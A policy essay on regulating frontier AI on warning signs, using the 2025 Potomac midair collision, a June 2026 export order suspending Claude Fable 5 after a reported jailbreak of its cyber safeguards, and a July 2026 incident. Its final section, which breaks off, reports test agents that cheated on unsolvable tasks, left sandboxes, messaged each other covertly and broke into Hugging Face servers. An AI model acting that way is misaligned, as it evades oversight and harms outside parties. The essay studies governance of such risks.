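# Regulating frontier AI on warning signs and near-misses before harm occurs

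## What it means to regulate on a warning sign

Safety rules usually tighten after an accident, but some laws let a public authority step in earlier, when a test goes badly, an inspector finds a crack, or an accident almost happens. Governments are now working out whether to regulate advanced AI this way. Their main concern is frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, whose worst feared effects have not happened yet. Other industries have faced the same problem for decades. In a recent case in civil aviation, warnings accumulated for years and no one was required to act on them.

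### The collision near Reagan National

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes. The jet was about to land on runway 33, which takes about 4% of the airport's arrivals. The helicopter was flying down Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet. According to the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), an urgent report from that March, a helicopter at the ceiling and over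 the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal glidepath, and the gap would be smaller farther from the bank.

Close encounters were common. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report on the accident, gives the fullest count. Between October 2021 and December 2024 the airport handled 944,179 commercial operations, and a commercial airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. That is 1.6% of operations, or about 390 events a month. In 210 of them the lateral gap was under 600 feet. In 85 the aircraft were within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically, roughly one operation in 11,000. The radar data don't show whether the pilots had each other in sight, so many of the 15,214 events were probably unremarkable, though this is less likely for the 85.

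The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation, had evidence of the danger before the midair collision near Washington, D.C. "The data was in their own systems," the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gave Congress the board's analysis of why the data did not lead to action. One problem was that nobody had defined how close was too close. FAA software designed to flag risky encounters generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them largely for compliance with the regulations and classed none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls throughout that period.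 An FAA manager conceded that reviewers might differ on what counted as a possible collision.

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of tower controllers proposed that the FAA move or abolish that stretch of Route 4. They made further proposals in later years. Their superiors never adopted the proposals, and the controllers recalled getting no explanation. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark hotspots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots concern movement on the surface and are not part of the specification for that kind of chart.

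None of these warnings triggered a required response. FAA representatives told the NTSB that a formal risk review starts when the airspace changes or when there is an existing safety issue, and that no number of close encounters automatically counted as a safety issue. FAA rules did require a yearly review of helicopter routes, but investigators found no evidence that this was happening at the airport. The board concluded that the FAA's air traffic arm knew of the danger and had several chances to identify it, but failed because its processes for analysing data and assessing risk did not work. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the failure to review the data and act on recommendations in its statement of probable cause, along with the placement of the route.

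Hindsight makes the warning signs look slightly clearer than they were, because one standard indicator suggested below-average risk. Near the airport, cockpit collision-avoidance systems ordered evasive manoeuvres 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, so an analyst using that indicator alone would have turned to another airport. But those systems suppress such orders below 900 feet on descent, so the indicator missed conflicts at the height where Route 4 ran under the approach.

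Recording near-misses does not by itself create a trigger, which is a rule that fixes which evidence obliges or permits an authority to act. The remedy in Washington was known and quick to apply: the FAA took that stretch of Route 4 off its charts on March 14, 2025, 44 days after the crash. Before the crash, no rule required anyone to give the controllers' proposal a reasoned answer. The NTSB has since asked the FAA for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of them. In February 2026, Homendy complained that the FAA had still not produced "a simple definition of what a close call is", as FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reported. The board later rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations, according to Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. *National Academies Warns of Continued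 Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the National Academies were still warning of risk at the airport in November 2026.

### Precursors, near-misses and hazards

A precursor is an observed event or condition that makes a later serious harm more likely, or shows it to be more likely than people thought. The 75-foot gap was a precursor, and would have been one even if no two aircraft had ever met there. A near-miss is a precursor in which a harmful sequence began but stopped short of serious harm, either because a safeguard worked or because of luck. The difference matters because a near-miss stopped by a safeguard is partly evidence that the safeguard works, as when a pilot climbs away after a cockpit alarm. When two aircraft pass 150 feet apart and neither crew notices, they avoid a collision by luck, and the next pair may not.

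AI adds two more kinds of evidence. A red-team finding is a weakness or dangerous behaviour found by testing a system as an adversary would. Usually nothing has yet gone wrong outside the test, so the finding concerns what the system could do in the wrong hands or setting. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or restrictions are required, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A threshold becomes a trigger only when somebody has the duty, or at least the power, to measure the ability and act on the result.

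A hybrid regime acts on precursors as well as on realized harm (death, injury, loss or damage that has already happened). Such regimes generally need a graded response, in which officials match the measure to the strength of the evidence, from a request for information up to a shutdown. Without the milder measures, an authority must either ignore a weak warning or react to it as if it were proof.

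In AI policy, two terms from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) mark the border between realized and potential harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the first. An "AI incident" is an event or circumstance, or a run of them, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes, directly or indirectly, harm of one of four kinds:

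- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD's companion term, "AI hazard", covers an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident but has not done so. A chatbot's advice that poisons a user is an incident, while the same advice given to a tester who knows better is a hazard. Applied to aviation, these terms would make the 15,214 encounters hazards and the collision an incident.

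Legal duties can depend on whether an event caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" rests mainly on realized harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, covers at least one kind of event that need not cause harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues also report that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near-misses, whereas the FAA already had near-miss records in 2024.

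### Why not wait

Waiting for casualties is a sensible policy when accidents are frequent and limited in scale. Suppose a power tool has a million users and injures one in 10,000 of them each year. The first year brings about 100 injuries, which is enough to find the fault, redesign the guard and compensate the injured. People are hurt in the meantime, but the harm is limited, and the authority never has to restrict tools that were safe all along. This approach fails for rare and very large accidents for two reasons. First, a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 90% chance of not happening in a given decade, so ten years without one do little to show whether the annual risk is 1% or zero. Second, the first disaster may do more harm than any later rule can prevent, and more than the responsible firm can pay for. Precursors help because there are more of them to learn from,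 as in Washington, where there were thousands of encounters but only one collision.

But precursors help only to the extent that their link to harm is sound. In aviation that link is mostly geometry, and everyone agrees that two aircraft 200 feet apart are closer to colliding than two a mile apart. People disagree about whether a model's behaviour in a laboratory test brings a real attack closer, and by how much.

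People also misread near-misses that they notice. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers and organizations judge a near-miss to be a success and so feel safer afterwards. They distinguished this felt risk from the calculated statistical risk, which a lucky escape does not reduce. In one of their experiments, two groups saw on-screen data about failures, and one group also read a paragraph of near-miss information. Because both groups had the failure data, a difference in their choices would point to an effect of that paragraph. Dillon and Tinsley's account predicts that the group with the extra information would feel safer and so be more willing to take risks.

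The later paper *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) limits the term to "chance-dependent good outcomes" and studies hazards such as hurricanes and a storm approaching an oil rig. People who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and made riskier decisions, according to the abstract quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015). The 2012 paper also covers the conditions under which a near-miss spurs people to act, so the effect is not inevitable.

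Choices made in a laboratory are modest evidence of how a safety agency behaves, but they fit what happened in Washington. Investigators there thought that controllers had probably become desensitized to near-misses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. Controllers may also have discounted alerts without any bias, because most alerts are false alarms. Homendy cites a 2007 study of 607 radar conflict alerts at 22 air traffic facilities, and an estimate that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisances. A controller who discounts alarms with that record is learning correctly from experience. Better alarms would help with that problem. If the cause is bias, the obvious repair is to decide what a given event will count as before it happens, so that relief at surviving it doesn't affect the judgment.

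### When a warning justifies the cost of acting

Settling that in advance requires some idea of how strong a warning has to be. Let p be the probability that serious harm follows if nobody acts, L the loss if it does, e the share of that loss which a given measure would avert, and C the cost of the measure. The authority imposes C whether or not the harm was really coming. In exchange it averts, on average, p × e × L. Acting is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the cost:

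p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C/(eL)

A measure that imposes little burden therefore needs little evidence. The larger the potential loss and the more the measure would reduce it, the less evidence is needed. The rule does not require harm to be more likely than not. For example, the NTSB expected that closing Route 4 only while runway 33 was in use for landings, or while airplanes were taking off in the opposite direction, would rarely inconvenience anyone, though it acknowledged a burden on police flights and Coast Guard patrols. Even a small p would have justified the closure because the potential loss was an airliner.

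For AI, the probability usually has to come from tests, and tests make mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of new models are hazardous and that a hazardous model, left alone, will cause a loss of $1 billion. A test catches 90% of hazardous models (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). Out of 1,000 models, 20 are hazardous, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones. So only 18 of the 116 flagged models, or about 15.5%, are hazardous. This is far below the roughly 90% that many people expect, because there are so many harmless models that false alarms outnumber the true ones.

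If the 116 flagged models take a second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first, it will flag, on average, 16.2 of the 18 hazardous models and 9.8 of the 98 harmless ones. A model that fails both tests therefore has about a 62% chance (16.2/26) of being hazardous.

Suppose the authority has two measures, each of which would avert half the loss. Restricting who may use the model costs $30 million, so it is justified if the probability of the loss is at least 30/(0.5 × 1,000), or 6%. Suspending the model costs $300 million, so the probability must be at least 60%.

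| Evidence | Probability that the model is hazardous | Restriction (needs 6%) | Suspension (needs 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 2% | No | No |
| One positive test | 15.5% | Yes | No |
| Two positive, independent tests | 62% | Yes | Yes |
| One positive, one negative, independent | 2% | No | No |
| Two positive tests that share all their errors | 15.5% | Yes | No |

This example shows why the response should be graded. One positive result supports the restriction but nothing harsher. A second positive result can justify measures up to a suspension, while a negative one can invalidate the first and leave no grounds for any measure.

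The example also shows why one mistaken intervention is little evidence against a policy. A false alarm is acting when no serious harm was coming, and a missed alarm is failing to act when it was. If the authority restricts every model that fails the first test, 98 of its 116 restrictions are false alarms, more than five in six. Even so, the restrictions avert $9 billion of losses at a total cost of $3.48 billion. The two hazardous models that passed the test are missed alarms.

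A real authority is most likely to go wrong on the last row of the table. Multiplying the evidence from two tests is valid only if their errors are independent. If both tests use the same automated grader, and it mistakes ordinary security advice for help with an attack, the second test will flag every harmless model that the first wrongly flagged. The probability then stays at 15.5% after the second positive, and a suspension would cost $300 million to avert about $78 million in expected losses. Even if the second test flags only half of the wrongly flagged models again, two positives raise the probability to about 25%, far short of the 60% needed to justify a suspension.

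Data sources that share a flaw can all miss a real danger as easily as they can all indicate a false one. The NTSB found an example at Reagan National Airport. The airline and the national data-sharing programme that the FAA supports both tracked cockpit orders to take evasive action. The programme's data showed some risk near two bridges farther from the runway, but neither data set showed the danger where the aircraft collided, because cockpit systems don't issue these orders below 900 feet. Since both data sets had the same gap, their agreement was not independent evidence that the spot was safe.

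The rule also has limits. The 62% in the example is so close to the threshold for a suspension that a false positive rate of 11% instead of 10% would lower it to 58%, too low to suspend. The example also assumes that every hazardous model causes the loss. If only a quarter did, the first positive result would imply a 3.9% chance of harm, too low even for the restriction. The possible loss, L, is the most difficult quantity. If L is $1 trillion, the threshold for a suspension falls to 0.06%. The average untested model already exceeds that at 2%, so under the rule the authority would suspend every model without running a single test. People who disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe could be will therefore disagree about how to respond to the same red-team finding, and better testing alone will not settle the disagreement.

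### Four questions for any trigger

These numbers are so uncertain that it matters a great deal who supplies them and who can challenge them. Four questions test whether a hybrid regime is adequate.

A trigger is credible if it is clear what evidence sets it off, who judges that evidence, and what the authority can then do, and if firms expect the authority to follow through. Reagan National did not meet the first condition because the FAA had no agreed measure of a close call.

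A decision about a warning sign is contestable if those affected can see the evidence, answer it and have someone independent review the decision. A developer facing suspension needs this to point out that the two tests used the same grader. People who think the authority is doing too little need it as well. The tower controllers recalled getting no explanation of why their proposals to move Route 4 were not adopted, and the working group that made the proposals had only informal standing.

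A regime that regulates on warning signs can be judged partly by whether it resists alarmism, a standing tendency to overstate warnings and so produce false alarms. Counting false alarms is not enough to judge this, because even a well-run regime will produce plenty of them. Better signs are whether officials started from a defensible base rate, chose a measure that fitted the evidence they had, and lifted that measure when a later test found no problem.

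One test of regulating on a warning sign is whether it resists capture, the distortion of a public decision to serve a regulated firm, its rival, or a political interest. A developer has reason to argue for a low p and a high C, and a competitor may have reason to argue the opposite. Pressure can also come from inside the authority. According to The Spokesman-Review, FAA employees told investigators that managers discouraged some reports because they made the facility "look bad". The FAA was responsible both for keeping traffic moving and for judging whether it was safe.

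## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5: acting on a disputed red-team finding

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that ended all users' access to two commercial AI models because of a red-team finding. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that developed the models, had released them three days earlier. Neither Anthropic nor the department claimed that the models had harmed anyone. Unlike the FAA, which had years of warnings about Route 4 and no rule that obliged it to respond, the department had about a day's warning and no rule on how serious a warning had to be before it could act.

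### Launch, warning and shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to the company's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its main protections included classifiers, smaller automated systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like help with a cyberattack. These were important because Fable 5 shares its model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

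On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. The bypass, or "jailbreak", was a way of prompting Fable to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

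The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official told Axios that there were hours of talks early that day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. In both accounts the government wanted the model withdrawn and Anthropic did not withdraw it, but they differ on whether Anthropic first had a fair chance to fix the jailbreak.

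A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. But by then Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and a report it believed was the government's source. The order barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

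### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day over the next few days, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The first easing came two weeks after the order, in a letter of June 26 described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the controls on Fable 5. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the main worry was who could get access to the models, since the approved users were known.

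On the same day, another developer announced a restricted launch. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the company had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a "small group of trusted partners". The company called the limit a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks. The briefing doesn't name the company, but the date and circumstances fit OpenAI and its GPT-5.6. Axios reported that OpenAI had called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable.

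Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments. He wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). In its own, more specific list of commitments, Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared voluntary standard.

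Few of these promises have much to do with the bypass. Anthropic addressed that by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The promises also cover models that Anthropic had yet to build. Anthropic couldn't sell its best product until the department relented, so it was in a poor position to refuse them, and the public accounts don't connect those wider terms to the evidence in Amazon's report.

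### How serious was the bypass?

Sacks argued that a jailbreak that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious. Lutnick's letter cited another, related concern, that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. There may have been a third reason. According to Semafor's reporting, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

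Anthropic called the finding minor. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names could also reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. If those tests are right, the order did little about the danger described in the report, because an attacker shut out of Fable could get the same help from another model. In the rule p × e × L > C, e (the share of the loss that a measure averts) was then close to zero.

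But the government could also worry about what else might get through Fable's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and on Fable it would have given the public something close to Mythos. How much Amazon's finding raised the probability of a universal jailbreak depends on how often testers find narrow bypasses in models whose safeguards otherwise hold. Anthropic maintains that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models have a universal jailbreak that an attacker could find, and that testers find a narrow bypass in all of those and in 95% of the rest. Finding a narrow bypass then raises the probability of a universal jailbreak only from 10% to 10.5%. If testers find one in only 30% of the rest, the probability rises to 27%. Neither side published an estimate of how often testers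 find narrow bypasses in otherwise sound models.

One other report, if accurate, would help the government's case more. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) passes on a claim that, four days before the order, the red-team lead at the UK government's AI safety institute spoke of "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The claim is third-hand, and Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

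There were few independent checks on the finding. Amazon has not published its report, the Commerce Department has not published an evaluation, and Anthropic itself made the comparison with other models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She got her copy from Anthropic, which she says is not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) reproduced. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said that Fable could write a "proof of concept" for a flaw, but only the Mythos models could turn that into a fully autonomous attack.

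The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing unit, was best placed to settle the matter. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding would count heavily against the government's account because it came from the department that issued the order, but the public has only Anthropic's report of it.

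### An export licence for a hosted model

The Commerce Department has no power designed for recalling a dangerous AI model, so it used its power over exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can publish a rule that controls an item, or act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice and comment. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), those letters usually concern particular buyers, and the breadth of the one sent to Anthropic was unprecedented.

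The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

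Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but it questions the order's scope. The second provision concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered every foreign person worldwide, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for that. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

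The order also assumed that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Sending a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export too. But users of a hosted model send prompts over the internet and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

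The department could reply that enough access to a model becomes a kind of transfer, because a rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive, because the regulations expressly exclude ordinary compiled software from the deemed export rule even though rivals can reverse-engineer it. The department could also reply, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop cyberattack tools. But the letter required a licence for the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

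Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework at least "facially plausible". Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, called treating a model's reply as a release "a considerable stretch". By these arguments, the department had a strong legal case only for controlling the model's weights, and that control would have affected almost no one except some of Anthropic's foreign employees.

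### Who could challenge the order

A company that thinks a federal agency has misread the evidence normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and argues that the agency acted arbitrarily. It cannot do this for export controls, because section 4821 of title 50 exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's rulemaking requirements and its chapter on judicial review. The company may still be able to claim that the agency violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its statutory powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited the second kind of claim to action entirely beyond an agency's powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. A court might therefore have ruled on whether access is an export, but it would probably never have considered how dangerous the bypass was, which was the question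 that divided Anthropic and the government.

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion, a small company that makes litigation software, filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on June 23. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, and it said losing Fable 5 did it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It asked the court to annul the order and block it in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarizes the complaint as arguing that the government exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Section 4821 leaves some room for that sort of claim.

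Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the order. The case ended without a ruling on the department's theory, so the department can use it again. An order that lasts 18 days is likely to end before a court can hear a challenge to it.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Among many other things, they asked which technical evaluations and red-team reports the order was based on, whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the statute required, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

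Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer in July before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reported that he testified that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none. An ordinary export licence application can go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their sign-off, so the instrument with the greatest immediate effect had the fewest people checking it. Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call and said it came from the government's own risk evaluation. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's function.

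### A threshold that nobody had published

Anthropic conceded in its June 30 account that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on ease of use, since the company source who spoke to Axios said Anthropic officials had told the administration that the technique was relatively simple.

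The government seems to have had its own capability threshold, but developers had no published test for it. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. If this threshold was the real trigger for the order, it is hard to see why the government waited until after the launch. Two people close to Anthropic said officials knew of the release in advance. One told Axios that the government did not object, and the other told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

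Developers now have good reason to expect action, even if they can't tell what evidence will prompt it. Under an executive order of June 2, they may voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't do so. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which the department would first identify the technical parameters that concern it and BIS could then publish a control in a category the regulations reserve for newly identified technologies. Developers would then at least know the threshold.

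### The case for acting first

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that the order took the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", while attackers kept comparable ones. Many of the signers had lost a tool they wanted to use, and most had probably not read Amazon's report, but Moussouris, who also signed, had read it.

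The best defence of the order starts with what officials could know that Friday. A technically capable firm had told them that the safeguards meant to keep the public from using a powerful hacking tool had failed in at least one place. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it could have paused access. Officials couldn't check that judgment in an afternoon. Wrongly suspending the model would also be easier to reverse than wrongly leaving it available. Anthropic can switch a hosted model off and on again, but nobody can undo a foreign intelligence service's discovery of a vulnerability. On that reasoning, a short suspension while CAISI ran tests was defensible even if the finding would probably prove minor.

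This supports a shorter and narrower order than the one Lutnick signed. The reported bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, yet the order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders. Evidence of Chinese access might justify including Mythos, but officials have not published any. They could have asked Anthropic to make Fable refuse all security work until the tests were done, or to limit it to trusted partners, as they asked the other developer to do two weeks later. If Anthropic is right that it got no details with the 90-minute demand, the government withheld the evidence from the people best able to fix the fault.

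One order is too few to show a standing tendency to overstate warnings, and the department lifted it once Anthropic had a new safeguard. Still, officials went almost directly from a request to a measure that closed the models to everyone, on what may have been a single positive test. The calls from the other five companies would strengthen that evidence only if those companies had done their own testing, because repeating Amazon's report would also repeat any errors in it.

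### Motive and interest

Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict before the order. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

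Sacks said that the suspicion of a political motive was wrong, and that the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable back on sale. The quick settlement fits his account. So does the request to the developer of what appears to be GPT-5.6, which suggests that concern about new models was not confined to one company. But that developer received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. The reason may be that Fable was already available to the public.

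The courts have given mixed signals about the earlier dispute. A federal judge in California seemed to think the Pentagon's designation might be retaliation, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*. A divided appeals panel in Washington, however, let the Pentagon exclude Claude, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Neither case concerns the June order. Hegseth's remark shows that one senior official, who did not sign the order, welcomed it for reasons unrelated to the bypass.

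Amazon's motives are equally hard to judge. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. That makes a self-serving false alarm less likely. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, and as a supplier, it may want to show the government that it takes security seriously. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards or when it first raised the problem with Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

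An investor's warning and a hostile administration's order can both be sound, but outsiders lacked the evidence to judge either. Just Security urged the department to publish guidance on what the threat was, how to remove it, and how likely other models were to have similar weaknesses. The department could have done this without describing the technique, by stating what the bypass let a user do and how other models performed on the same tasks.

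## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: a warning that fell below the legal threshold

Ten days after Fable 5 went back on sale, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took nine days to realize they were responsible. The June order against Anthropic rested on a finding about what a model might help an attacker do, but in July the models carried out the attack themselves. Even so, California officials concluded that the state's law on frontier developers, the first of its kind in the country, did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

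### A test that reached a real company

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, it had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. It ran the models as agents, which could use software tools and work through long tasks by themselves, in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

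Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI invited two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had worked out how to leave messages for each other on an internal service. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

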